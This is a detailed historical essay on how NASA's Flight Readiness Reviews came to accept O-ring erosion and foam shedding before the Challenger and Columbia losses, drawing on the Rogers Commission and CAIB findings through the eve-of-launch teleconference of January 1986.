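# Flight readiness reviews and the normalization of deviance before the Challenger and Columbia losses

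## The two accidents and the review that cleared each launch

The Flight Readiness Review (FRR) was the series of meetings in which NASA and its contractors certified a Space Shuttle mission as ready to launch. It began with the companies that built the hardware and ended with a conference led by NASA Headquarters, and officials signed for their part of the vehicle during the process. Challenger was lost on 28 January 1986 and Columbia on 1 February 2003, each with all seven people aboard, on missions that had passed the review. In both cases, the fault that destroyed the vehicle had appeared on earlier flights, and NASA had examined it and continued launching.

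### The two losses

Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m., when the air near the pad was 36 degrees Fahrenheit, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. The *Report to the President* (1986) by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructs the flight from film and telemetry. Within the first second, a puff of gray smoke came from a joint low on the right-hand booster rocket. Eight blacker puffs followed, and then the cameras recorded nothing more at the joint until a small flame appeared at about 59 seconds. The airstream bent the growing flame onto the large fuel tank beside the booster and onto the strut connecting them. The tank began leaking hydrogen at about 65 seconds. At 72 seconds the strut gave way and the booster swung into the tank, and a second later the propellants burned almost explosively. Aerodynamic forces tore the crew's vehicle apart.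 The crew could not escape because the Shuttle had no survivable way to abort while its boosters were firing.

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003 and was lost 16 days later. According to the investigators' summary, which Spaceflight Now published, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds into the flight and opened a breach in the front edge of the left wing. The crew completed their mission in orbit with the damaged wing. Ron Cowen, summarizing the investigators' first detailed account in 2003, wrote that superheated gas entered through the breach during the return, the wing deformed, and the vehicle broke up. Investigators later fired a chunk of the same foam at a mock-up of the wing's edge, and it left a hole 16 by 17 inches across, Spaceflight Now reported.

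Most of what outsiders know about the reviews comes from the two official investigations. President Reagan created the first by executive order within a week of the Challenger accident. It is usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, a former secretary of state. Its members included the astronauts Neil Armstrong and Sally Ride and the physicist Richard Feynman. They held public hearings, drew on technical teams of NASA staff who had played no part in the launch, and reported on 6 June 1986. The commission traced the accident to a faulty joint design that NASA and its contractor had failed to recognize, then failed to fix, and finally treated as an acceptable risk. It also called the decision to launch flawed.

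NASA set up the second body, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), within a day of the accident, with retired admiral Harold Gehman as chair, according to the Space.com article *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*. The CAIB published its main findings in August 2003. It concluded that NASA's management practices were as much a cause of the accident as the foam.

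### The parts that failed

A Shuttle on the pad had three main elements. The winged Orbiter carried the crew, the External Tank held liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen for the Orbiter's engines, and two Solid Rocket Boosters supplied most of the thrust at liftoff. NASA split the management among three centers. Johnson, in Houston, managed the Orbiter. Marshall, in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the tank, the boosters and the Orbiter's main engines. Kennedy, in Florida, assembled the Shuttle and launched it. The company Morton Thiokol built the booster motors.

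Thiokol shipped each motor to Florida as four steel segments already filled with propellant. Workers there stacked the segments, closing three joints that engineers called field joints because they were assembled on site. At each joint, the tang, which was the bottom rim of the upper segment, slid into the clevis, a U-shaped channel around the top of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each about 0.28 inch thick, ran around the joint to seal the gap between the tang and the clevis's inner wall. The primary ring was meant to hold the gas, and the secondary ring was its backup. A heat-resistant putty filled the space between the segments on the propellant side.

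The Rogers Commission explained how the seal was supposed to work. At ignition, combustion gas pushed the putty outward, compressing the air ahead of it, and that air forced the primary ring into the gap. This had to happen almost at once, because the same pressure bent the steel and widened the gap, an effect engineers called joint rotation. In the lower field joints, the gap grew by roughly 0.029 inch at the primary ring and 0.017 inch at the secondary. A ring that had not yet seated had to spring out to follow the metal, which cold rubber does slowly.

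Engineers named two problems in these joints, neither of which the designers had expected. Erosion meant that hot gas had burned away some of the rubber, which could happen even to a ring that was sealing well if a jet of gas came through a hole in the putty. Blow-by meant that gas had passed a ring before it sealed. The joint between the motor and its nozzle also had two O-rings and suffered the same kinds of damage, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint.

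The External Tank held propellants at minus 297 and minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit. Without foam insulation, they would have boiled, and thick ice would have formed on the outside of the tank, where it could break off at launch and hit the Orbiter. Machines sprayed an inch or two of foam over most of the surface. Workers built up thicker pieces by hand around the fittings, including the bipod ramps, two wedges of foam at the forward attachment between the tank and the Orbiter. The piece that struck Columbia came from the left bipod ramp.

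The foam could hit the Orbiter's heat shield, which consisted of tiles over much of the body and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard composite, along the front edges of the wings. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), parts of this shield were so delicate that a light press of the thumbnail left a mark. The specification required tiles and panels to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped from one foot. Designers could accept such a low figure because they assumed that only tiny pieces of debris would ever reach the Orbiter, and a separate requirement barred the tank from shedding dangerous debris.

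### How a mission won approval in 1986

The formal process began when the Associate Administrator for Space Flight sent a message from Headquarters setting the dates of the final review and each step before it. For Challenger's last mission, 51-L, Associate Administrator Jesse Moore sent the message on 13 December 1985, and managers at the three centers issued matching instructions in the first days of January.

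NASA managed the Shuttle program at four levels, with Level I at the top. At Level IV, the contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready to fly. Joseph Kilminster signed for Thiokol's motors on 9 January. The certificates went to Level III, the project managers at the NASA centers. Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at Marshall. Marshall also required a presentation to its center director, William Lucas, so a booster problem had to pass through a contractor, a project office and a center director before anyone outside Huntsville ruled on it. At Kennedy, the center director chaired the Level III review, which covered the launch site's equipment.

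Level II was the program manager in Houston, Arnold Aldrich. His office managed the Certification of Flight Readiness, a document that each part of the program endorsed. Kilminster and Mulloy signed the boosters' endorsement on 15 January. According to a NASA team whose study the Rogers Commission printed as an appendix, the projects and their contractors certified that the design was adequate, that the hardware met its design and performance requirements, that the required paperwork was in order, and that the element was ready at every stage from manufacture to checkout at the launch site. The signature therefore covered the design as well as the workmanship, so a perfectly built booster with a flawed design did not strictly qualify unless someone with the authority to do so had excused the flaw.

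The Level I review took place the same day, about two weeks before launch, which was the usual interval. Moore chaired it, and Aldrich, the center directors, the project managers, NASA's chief engineer and senior people from the contractors attended. On 23 January Moore declared 51-L ready to fly, provided that crews finished the open work, the countdown went well, and the review's remaining action items were closed.

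A Mission Management Team took over responsibility 48 hours before a launch and kept it until the crew had left the vehicle after landing. It held a scheduled "L-1" meeting one day before the planned launch to close leftover actions, hear about new or continuing anomalies and go over the weather. Challenger's L-1 meeting was on 25 January because the launch had not yet slipped to the 28th. No technical issue came up. The team had no member from NASA's safety staff, which the Rogers Commission discovered only after many hours of testimony in which no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

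NASA's own team concluded that everyone had followed the established procedure for 51-L, but that the reviews had not addressed critical booster safety issues. The Commission went through several inches of readiness paperwork and found no mention of the O-rings. NASA was still using revised versions of the FRR, the readiness certificate and the Mission Management Team when Columbia flew.

### The labels

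A review's options for handling a known problem depended heavily on how people had classified it. The oldest classification graded parts by the consequences of failure. A component was Criticality 1 if its failure alone could cause the loss of the crew or the vehicle, and Criticality 1R (for "redundant") if it had a backup that would also have to fail. Criticality 2 and 2R were the equivalent grades for loss of the mission, and everything else was Criticality 3. Engineers were to assign these grades using worst-case assumptions.

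A 1977 rule required Shuttle subsystems to be "fail-safe", meaning that the mission could still end successfully after a failure. A Criticality 1 part broke that rule by definition, so it could fly only with a waiver, a formal permission to depart from a requirement. The part's entry in NASA's Critical Items List included a "rationale for retention", the written case for flying it anyway. This was one form of what Shuttle managers called a flight rationale. NASA reclassified the field joint from 1R to 1 in December 1982 and granted its waiver in March 1983. The heat shield needed no waiver of this kind because the 1977 rule exempted thermal protection from the start, along with primary structure and pressure vessels.

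Marshall also labeled problems that had already occurred, logging each in a tracking system with a number, a criticality code and a running record of what engineers had decided. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, any open problem coded 1, 1R, 2 or 2R was a launch constraint, which blocked the next flight until engineers had fixed the problem or shown good reason to conclude that it would not occur on that flight. Mulloy described a looser practice when he testified to the Rogers Commission. He said a constraint meant that the project had to present the latest data at the FRR and show that the damage was still "within our experience base" and that the earlier analysis still held. Unlike the written rule, this practice allowed the problem to happen again, provided it was no worse than before.

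An In-Flight Anomaly was a formal label for an unexpected event during a mission. Once the program applied this label, a named NASA organization had to resolve the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. A 1981 procedure required the responsible project to bring charts, a sketch of the problem area and a signed closeout form to a Level II board.

By Columbia's time the closing arguments had a vocabulary of their own, and the CAIB reprinted the definitions:

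| Label | What it meant |
|---|---|
| In-family | A problem the program had seen, analyzed and understood before. Performance outside the limits could count too, if the program specifically approved it. |
| Out of family | Performance outside the expected range, or something not seen before. |
| Accepted risk | A threat that was known and understood and could not be completely eliminated, but was unlikely to recur and was tolerable. |
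| No safety-of-flight issue | A threat that was known and understood and posed no danger to crew or vehicle. |

"Accepted risk" meant that a problem posed a known danger, while "no safety-of-flight issue" meant that it posed none. Either classification was enough to clear the next mission for launch. Both depend on the problem being understood, but neither definition includes a test for that.

### One small fault, opened and closed

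In a hypothetical case, technicians taking apart a recovered booster find a crack in a small bracket that holds a sensor cable. They file a problem report. Marshall logs it and codes it 2R, because a second cable carries the same reading and losing both could end a mission early. That code makes the crack a launch constraint, and the program also lists it as an In-Flight Anomaly.

The contractor can now fit a stronger bracket, test it and close the problem by removing the cause, or it can argue that the existing bracket is safe to fly. Its engineers find no soot on the broken surface, which suggests that the bracket cracked when the booster hit the sea. In the laboratory, a cracked bracket still holds at twice the flight load. The project manager accepts the argument at Level III, the Level II board signs the closeout form, and at Level I the bracket gets one line on a chart. The bracket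 flies again unchanged. Two missions later another one cracks, and the engineers use the first crack as a precedent. Because the new crack is no longer than the old one, they call it in-family and reuse the earlier rationale.

During Challenger's preparation, one fault was corrected by replacing a part and another was judged harmless. One of the studs that held the right booster to the pad had to stretch at least 0.0599 inch under tension, but it reached only 0.0570, then 0.0559 on a second try. Workers replaced it, got 0.0604 from the new stud and closed the report. In December 1985 a motor segment stood outdoors through a rainstorm, and water ran out of its lower cover. After a call to Thiokol's staff at the site, it was decided that the water would do no harm, and workers wiped the surfaces with lint-free cloths and continued stacking the segments. The NASA team that reviewed these records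 for the Rogers Commission found that neither episode had contributed to the accident, though it also noted that nobody had a way to check a finished field joint for trapped rainwater.

Nothing in the bracket story was improper, and no Shuttle program could redesign every part that cracked. The danger comes when people go through the same steps, flight after flight, with a part whose failure would kill the crew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the way a group gradually comes to treat departures from expected performance as normal. She developed the idea from the Challenger case, and the CAIB applied it to Columbia. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, so the board did not reach the idea independently.

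## How O-ring erosion came to be accepted, 1977 to 1986

Engineers at Marshall objected to the booster's field joint more than three years before the first Shuttle flight, before any O-ring had burned. They objected because the joint bent the wrong way under pressure.

Thiokol had based the joint on the one in the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with one of the best records of any solid-fuel design. In the Titan, the insulation of neighboring segments fitted tightly together, and its designers did not intend the single O-ring behind it to take most of the pressure. Thiokol's version had only putty in front of the rings, which had to hold the pressure themselves. Thiokol also lengthened the tang to fit a second ring, and the longer tang bent more easily.

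### A gap that opened instead of closing

Thiokol's analysis predicted that ignition would push the tang and clevis together and squeeze the O-rings harder. In 1977 the company tested a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The steel held, but the tang and clevis moved apart. Arnold Thompson, Thiokol's supervisor of structures, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) that the gap at the primary ring grew by as much as 0.052 inch. Thiokol reported the result to Marshall but did not believe it would cause significant problems, and scheduled no further test to settle the question.

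Marshall's engineers took the result much more seriously. In October 1977 Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable" and that the best long-term fix was to redesign the tang. He then drafted two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed and sent to Glenn Eudy, Marshall's chief engineer for the motor. In the first, in January 1978, Ray called for shims, thin metal strips that would tighten the joint, and warned that hot gas could leak and cause a catastrophic failure. In the second, a year later, he called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable" and pointed out that the secondary ring could lose contact with the metal. George Hardy, who then managed the booster project, received a copy of the second memo. Thiokol apparently received neither, and the commission found no reply from Eudy.

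Ray based his claim about the secondary ring on a measurement, which he described at a Rogers Commission hearing in May 1986. Engineers had screwed a pressure gauge into the port between the two rings. As the joint rotated, the space between the rings grew and the pressure in it fell below atmospheric pressure. When the pressure inside the case reached 700 or 800 pounds per square inch, the gauge reading returned to atmospheric pressure. Ray concluded that the joint had vented to the atmosphere and that the secondary ring was off its seat.

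In early 1979 Ray also visited two O-ring manufacturers, one of them with Eudy, and described a gap of 0.041 inch. One manufacturer suggested considering a different type of seal. Experts at the other, Parker Seal, wanted the gap as close to zero as possible. Ray recalled that they advised NASA in a letter to do all the testing it could to satisfy itself that the joint would work.

Eudy told the commission that he had not pressed for a redesign because the production line was already running, and he guessed that starting again would have taken about two years. He also relied heavily on test firings. Thiokol fired seven development and qualification motors in Utah, took them apart and found no O-ring erosion. This was real evidence, but Thiokol fired the motors lying on their sides, and workers had smoothed the putty beforehand, which they did not do on flight motors. Eudy also cited the Titan,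 but Commissioner Joseph Sutter rejected that comparison because a Titan came back in pieces, so nobody could inspect its joints after a flight.

In 1980 NASA set up a committee to judge whether the Shuttle was fit to fly, and it raised many of the same doubts. The committee asked for full-scale firings at propellant temperatures from 40 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and for a burst test with one of the joint's two O-rings removed. It noted that one of the rings had leaked in an earlier burst test. NASA answered that its existing and planned tests, with larger O-rings and thicker shims, were enough to verify the joint. The committee accepted the motor as certified that September.

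### The first burned ring and the lost backup

In November 1980 NASA entered the joint in the Critical Items List as Criticality 1R, the grade for a part with a working backup. The entry did not support the grade. According to the entry, the secondary ring lost compression once the motor reached about 40 percent of maximum pressure, and nobody knew whether it would seal if the primary ring failed after that. Arnold Aldrich, the program manager in 1986, told the commission he would have called such a part Criticality 1.

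The first burned O-ring came from the second Shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981. Hot gas had removed 0.053 inch of rubber from a primary ring in the right booster, almost a fifth of its thickness. This was the deepest erosion found in a field joint on any recovered booster. Reviewers for STS-3 did not discuss the erosion at any level, although they discussed other anomalies, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty had caused the erosion and began testing ways of applying the putty. The putty's manufacturer meanwhile discontinued it, and the boosters flew with a different brand from the summer of 1983.

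Marshall's managers accepted Ray's view of the secondary ring in 1982, after high-pressure O-ring tests and tests of a new lightweight case. On 17 December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1. The new entry listed the effect of a leak as loss of the mission, vehicle and crew.

Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the argument for flying with one dependable seal. He cited the Titan's record, the leak checks, the water-pressure tests and the static firings. Although he was arguing for flying without a backup, he also cited a new test in which the joint had moved by only 0.030 inch, which he took to mean that the secondary ring would stay in place and work as a backup. McIntosh later told the commission that he had been "hoping for 1R."

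The waiver then moved through NASA with little discussion. The Rogers Commission found that a Marshall board chaired by Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, approved the change on 21 January 1983. Glynn Lunney, then the program manager in Houston, approved it without convening the board that normally ruled on changes to requirements, after talking with Mulloy by telephone and getting written agreement from some Johnson offices. Michael Weeks signed for Headquarters on 28 March, a week before STS-6 launched. Aldrich and a colleague said in interviews that the waiver went through so that STS-6 could fly, which Weeks denied. He explained that people in the program considered the boosters one of their least worrying components.

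Several managers still believed that the joint had a backup. Lunney testified that he expected two working seals unless the dimensions of a joint's parts combined in the worst possible way. Hardy, Mulloy and Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, held much the same view. Lovingood added that even a badly matched joint had a backup for roughly the first 170 milliseconds of ignition. They may have been right about most joints, but NASA graded parts on worst-case assumptions, and the managers' qualification appears in neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver.

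The CAIB's chapter on the parallels between the two accidents says that the joint was later demoted to 1R, but the Rogers Commission's documents show the opposite change, from 1R to 1. They also show that several records at Thiokol and Marshall still called the joint 1R long after the change, which may explain the confusion.

### The 1984 flight rationale

After flight 41-B in February 1984, inspectors found erosion of 0.040 inch in a field joint and 0.039 inch in a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and the managers preparing the next flight, 41-C, had to explain why it could go ahead. The argument they settled on in March 1984 became the standard justification for continuing to fly despite seal damage.

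Thiokol's argument for accepting erosion assumed that hot gas reached a ring only through a hole in the putty. The gas would come through as a narrow jet and cut into the rubber only until it had filled the small space between the putty and the ring. Thiokol calculated that the jet could remove at most 0.090 inch in that time. In a laboratory test, a ring with slightly more simulated erosion, 0.095 inch, had still sealed at 3,000 psi, about three times the motor's pressure.

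The margin was 0.005 inch, or about 5 percent. Mulloy described a much larger margin to the commission, a factor of about two and a half. He got it by comparing the 0.053 inch of erosion seen on STS-2 with a test ring that had sealed after losing 0.125 inch. Alton Keel, the commission's executive director, pointed out that the reviews had relied on figures of 0.090 and 0.095 inch, and Mulloy agreed.

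The rationale depended on the primary ring sealing, which was in doubt, and this was a bigger problem than the size of the margin. Mulloy later explained that 0.090 inch was the maximum erosion for a primary ring that sealed. If the ring did not seal, gas would keep flowing past it to fill the space beyond and would burn away more rubber.

Engineers outside Thiokol raised doubts at the time. Keith Coates at Marshall wrote in February that Thiokol had not dealt with the sealing ability of an eroded ring and that its plans to solve the problem were "very weak." George Morefield, chief engineer of United Space Boosters, told Mulloy that the Titan had flown more than a thousand such joints without a failure and that he considered the Shuttle's joint more likely to fail. He suggested setting up a panel to ask whether the joint needed putty.

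According to the Rogers Commission's appendix on the reviews, the idea of "acceptable" erosion first appeared on 8 March 1984, at a Marshall review for 41-C. Mulloy used similar charts at the Level I review later that month, and Headquarters approved the flight, accepting that some erosion might occur.

Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, directed Mulloy to conduct a formal review of the joint seals. However, officials marked this action item as outside the Flight Readiness Review, so Marshall did not have to finish it before 41-C flew. The action item was due on 30 May 1984. Thiokol produced a plan that month, and the final response came in August 1985.

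Flight 41-D returned with 0.028 inch of erosion in a field joint and 0.046 inch in a nozzle joint, and for the first time soot had passed a primary ring in one of these joints. By September 1984 the language had changed again, and Mulloy described the erosion as "allowable," first at Marshall and then at Level I. The word replaced "acceptable," which had described a judgment about particular damage, and it suggested that the design came with an erosion limit, although its designers had expected no erosion.

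### How the leak check made holes

One cause of the erosion was a leak test. After stacking the segments, workers pumped gas into the space between each joint's two rings and checked whether the pressure held. At low pressure the putty could hold the gas back on its own, so a joint with a faulty primary ring might pass. NASA and Thiokol therefore raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 psi. At 200 psi the gas could blow through the putty and reveal a faulty ring, but it also left more holes in the putty for hot gas to come through at ignition.

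The Rogers Commission compared the test pressures with the damage:

| Joint | Leak-check pressure | Flights with erosion or blow-by |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 50 or 100 psi | One of the first nine flights |
| Field | 200 psi | More than half |
| Nozzle | 50 psi | 12 percent |
| Nozzle | 100 psi | 56 percent |
| Nozzle | 200 psi | 88 percent |

These counts cover few flights, and other things changed over the same period, including the brand of putty. But people inside the program had reached the same conclusion before the accident. Miller warned about the leak check in February 1984, and Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, wrote in April that the higher pressure might increase the chance of erosion. Russell and Mulloy both told the commission they had understood the connection. They kept the higher pressure because it assured them that the primary ring could seal. Marshall had asked Thiokol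 in December 1983 for data on how the test affected the putty, and Marshall engineers were still complaining in March 1985 that Thiokol had done nothing in response.

### Cold weather and flight 51-C

Flight 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 after an exceptional cold spell in Florida. Thiokol calculated that the O-rings were at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Two field joints had both erosion and blow-by, and both nozzle joints had blow-by. The deepest erosion was 0.038 inch, less than on STS-2, but the soot worried Thiokol's engineers more. In one field joint, soot had blackened the grease between the rings along 110 degrees of the circumference. Heat had also affected a secondary ring for the first time.

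Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialized in the seals, thought the damage on 51-C was of a different kind. He told the commission that on earlier flights a jet of gas had typically cut into a ring that had already sealed. On 51-C, he said, the gas had flowed around a ring that was still moving into place, which removed rubber much faster, so the ring had to seal before it burned away.

A week after the launch of 51-C, Mulloy sent an urgent message ordering a full history of O-ring damage for the next review. Thiokol gave its most detailed briefing so far on 8 February and, for the first time in the review process, named temperature as a factor. Its engineers wrote that low temperature had increased the probability of blow-by. They said the next flight could behave the same way, but concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." They also described the temperature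 change before 51-C as the worst in Florida's history, which made a repeat seem unlikely.

Less information reached the higher levels of review. On 12 February, Mulloy presented an 18-page analysis, including the point about temperature, to a Marshall review. At the Level I review nine days later, he used two charts that didn't mention temperature. The charts referred back to the 41-C review and described the blow-by as an acceptable risk because of limited exposure and "redundancy," although the joint had officially lacked redundancy for two years.

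Thiokol ran laboratory tests that spring to measure how well an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal as a joint opened. Engineers squeezed a piece of O-ring between two metal plates, then moved the plates apart about as far and as fast as a real joint opened.

| Temperature | What the O-ring did |
|---|---|
| 100°F | Stayed in contact with the metal |
| 75°F | Lost contact for 2.4 seconds |
| 50°F | Had not regained contact after 10 minutes, when the engineers stopped the test |

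In August, Russell told Marshall that the secondary ring would seal if needed during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, that its chances fell between 170 and 330 milliseconds, and that it had only a slight chance between 330 and 600 milliseconds. Even the 2.4-second delay at 75°F was four times as long as the full 600 milliseconds. The test showed that cold could remove the spring on which a late seal depended. It did not show that a cold joint would fail, because it measured only the spring of the rubber, without gas pressure to push the ring into the gap. A Thiokol presentation to Marshall on 10 September discussed the resiliency of the secondary ring without mentioning temperature.

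### Flight 51-B and the launch constraint

The most serious warning came from flight 51-B, launched on 29 April 1985. Workers in Utah did not open its left nozzle joint until 25 June, after another Shuttle had flown. The primary ring had lost 0.171 inch, more than half its thickness, and had apparently never sealed. The secondary ring had held but had also eroded by 0.032 inch.

The erosion was almost twice the supposed maximum of 0.090 inch, and Thiokol had since lowered its prediction to 0.070 inch. Mulloy said the calculation did not apply because it covered only rings that sealed. He and his colleagues blamed the joint's leak check, which had been done at only 100 psi, and reasoned that putty had hidden a faulty ring. Later nozzle joints would be checked at 200 psi. At a hearing, the astronaut Sally Ride asked Mulloy why this result did not cast doubt on the analysis of the field joint.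 He answered that field joints were already being checked at 200 psi, so their primary rings were known to be able to seal.

That answer was reasonable but incomplete. A leak check could find a ring that was damaged or badly seated when workers assembled the joint, but it could not show how quickly a cold ring would move at ignition.

Mulloy presented the problem to Level I on 2 July as "closed," with the stronger leak check as the solution. He also offered, for the first time, a rationale for accepting erosion of a secondary ring, but did not mention that the damage had far exceeded the prediction.

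In the same period, Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. It applied from flight 51-F onward, and Mulloy, who had authority over it, waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last mission. He and Lawrence Wear, Marshall's manager for the motor, testified that the waiver covered that mission too. Mulloy and the committee placed no similar constraint on the field joint, even though its secondary ring was less reliable than the nozzle joint's.

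NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II. The Rogers Commission found that neither Aldrich in Houston nor Jesse Moore, the associate administrator who chaired the Level I review, knew about the constraint, the reason for it or the waivers. Thiokol's witnesses also said they had not known about the constraint, although the company's letters cited the number of the record that contained it.

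Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, on 31 July to make sure management understood how serious the erosion was. In the memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, he argued that if a field joint failed as the 51-B nozzle joint had, it would be "a jump ball" whether the secondary ring would hold, and that people could die. He asked for a dedicated team to work first on the field joint.

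On 19 August Thiokol and Marshall briefed Headquarters on the full history of the O-ring damage. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint the most critical concern, but concluded that it was safe to keep flying if each joint passed a 200 psi leak check, was free of contamination and had the required squeeze on its O-rings. The Rogers Commission judged that Headquarters had heard enough to require a fix before the next flight. Aldrich was not part of this exchange, and he later called the omission a critical breakdown.

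Lund announced a task force the next day. Thiokol sent NASA 43 design concepts for the field joint and 20 for the nozzle joint. Thompson also wanted quicker measures, including thicker shims and slightly larger O-rings. The larger rings would not fit the joints Thiokol assembled at its factory, and Thompson testified that some people feared workers would confuse two nearly identical sizes.

By October, members of the task force were complaining that they could not get support from the rest of the company. Robert Ebeling, who managed Thiokol's work on the ignition system, began a report with "HELP!" and wrote that the team was being delayed by every possible means. He later told the other members that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When the commission asked whether he had said this to anyone else, he said he had, but "not to the right people."

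### From "experience base" to no anomalies

While the task force struggled, the review charts described new damage more and more briefly. On flight 51-I in August 1985, a nozzle O-ring eroded by 0.064 inch, and Mulloy's project listed this at Level I as "within experience base." The 1984 rationale had at least compared the damage with a calculated limit, whereas the new phrase compared it only with damage from earlier flights, a record that grew with each shuttle that returned.

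Readers can follow the wording flight by flight in the Rogers Commission's appendix. The erosion depths below are the greatest measured in each type of joint.

| Flight and launch date | Damage to the O-rings | Treatment in later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Field joint 0.053 inch | Not discussed |
| STS-6, April 1983 | Heat effects in both nozzle joints | Not discussed |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Field 0.040, nozzle 0.039 | "Acceptable" erosion |
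| 41-C, April 1984 | Nozzle 0.034 | Discussed at a lower level, absent from Level I |
| 41-D, August 1984 | Field 0.028, nozzle 0.046, blow-by | "Allowable" erosion |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Field 0.038, blow-by in field and nozzle joints | "Acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, April 1985 | Nozzle 0.068 | Not mentioned |
| 51-B, April 1985 | Nozzle 0.171, secondary ring 0.032, blow-by | "Closed" by a stronger leak check |
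| 51-G, June 1985 | Nozzle 0.023, blow-by | Not mentioned |
| 51-I, August 1985 | Nozzle 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | Nozzle 0.075, blow-by in two field joints | Nozzle erosion "within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | Nozzle 0.039, blow-by | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, January 1986 | Field 0.004, nozzle 0.011, blow-by | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

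Flight 61-A had the first field-joint blow-by since 51-C, but the Level I chart mentioned only the nozzle. Managers discussed the damage from 61-B at a Marshall review on 2 December, and two days later Mulloy described it as within the experience base. At the Level I review on 11 December, the entry for 61-B listed no anomalies, which was plainly wrong by the ordinary meaning of the word.

Aldrich gave the commission a partial explanation. He had reviewed the anomalies that the booster project sent to his office for closure and found that the project had not classified O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports on it had reached him. Once people at Marshall regarded erosion as expected, they had no reason to report it through that system.

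On 6 December, Russell wrote to Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the motor project, giving 17 reasons to close the O-ring problems, including tests still to be done. McDonald sent the request to Marshall four days later but noted that a full solution would take some time. When William Rogers, the commission's chairman, asked Russell why he would close a problem that his team was still trying to fix, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Russell also told the commission that Marshall's director of engineering wanted to clear out problems that had been open for more than six months.

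Marshall's tracking system recorded Thiokol's request on 18 December and marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy and Wear both testified that they had rejected the request and that the staff who ran the system had closed the problem by mistake. Mulloy said this was also why the constraint did not come up in the reviews for 51-L, since quality staff normally alerted managers to open problems. The dates support his explanation only in part, because the last of those reviews took place on 15 January, eight days before the closure.

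At that review Mulloy reported no major problems and no anomalies on 61-C, which had launched three days earlier. The rest of the readiness paperwork did not mention the O-rings either. Mulloy later testified that everyone in the program had known about the erosion and that the review record showed it. The commission disagreed about the record, and people long disputed whether he and others had concealed the problem.

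### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

High crosswinds forced NASA to call off Challenger's launch on 27 January. The forecast for the next morning was clear skies and severe cold. At about 1 p.m., Wear asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns about the temperature, and the question reached Ebeling in Utah. He called a meeting of engineers, who were alarmed. McDonald, at Kennedy for the launch, obtained a forecast of 22°F overnight and about 26°F at the planned launch time, and asked Lund's engineers to prepare a recommendation.

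In a first call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol advised waiting until noon or the afternoon. Lovingood understood this as a recommendation to delay and suggested warning Aldrich. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's Shuttle projects and was Mulloy's superior, understood the call as only raising questions that needed to be examined. He told the commission that he had made the decision not to take the matter to Level II.

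The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. and connected 34 people at Marshall, Kennedy and Thiokol's plant in Utah. Boisjoly argued that cold would make the rubber harder and the grease thicker, so the primary ring would take longer to seal. If it took too long, the joint would have opened too far for the secondary ring to help. He said pressing a cold ring into the gap was like forcing in a brick instead of a sponge.

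Someone on the call objected that flight 61-A had suffered blow-by at 75°F. Boisjoly, who had inspected the hardware from 51-C, replied that the soot on that flight had been much worse. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage, and their omission of the undamaged flights became the basis of a separate explanation of the accident.

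Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch unless the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Mulloy asked Joseph Kilminster, who managed Thiokol's booster program, for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend launching.

Mulloy challenged the reasoning. He said the 1982 rationale had already assumed a joint with only one effective seal, and nothing in the new data changed that. Thiokol's charts included two tests at 30°F in which an O-ring had sealed under gas pressure, though the tests used a special fixture, not an actual joint. Mulloy also objected to creating a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He acknowledged saying something like a 53-degree limit might prevent a launch until April, but he did not believe the people in Utah had heard it. Hardy, by now Marshall's deputy director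 of science and engineering, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about 30 minutes. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad for the managers and stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but these did not persuade them either. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of launching.

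Thiokol's managers took the fact that an O-ring had sealed after losing 0.125 inch as evidence that the primary ring could withstand three times the worst earlier erosion. That factor was correct for the erosion on 51-C, but it was only about 2.4 for the 0.053 inch lost on STS-2. The managers also concluded that the secondary ring would be in position to seal if the primary did not, even though the joint's official criticality rating ruled out relying on it.

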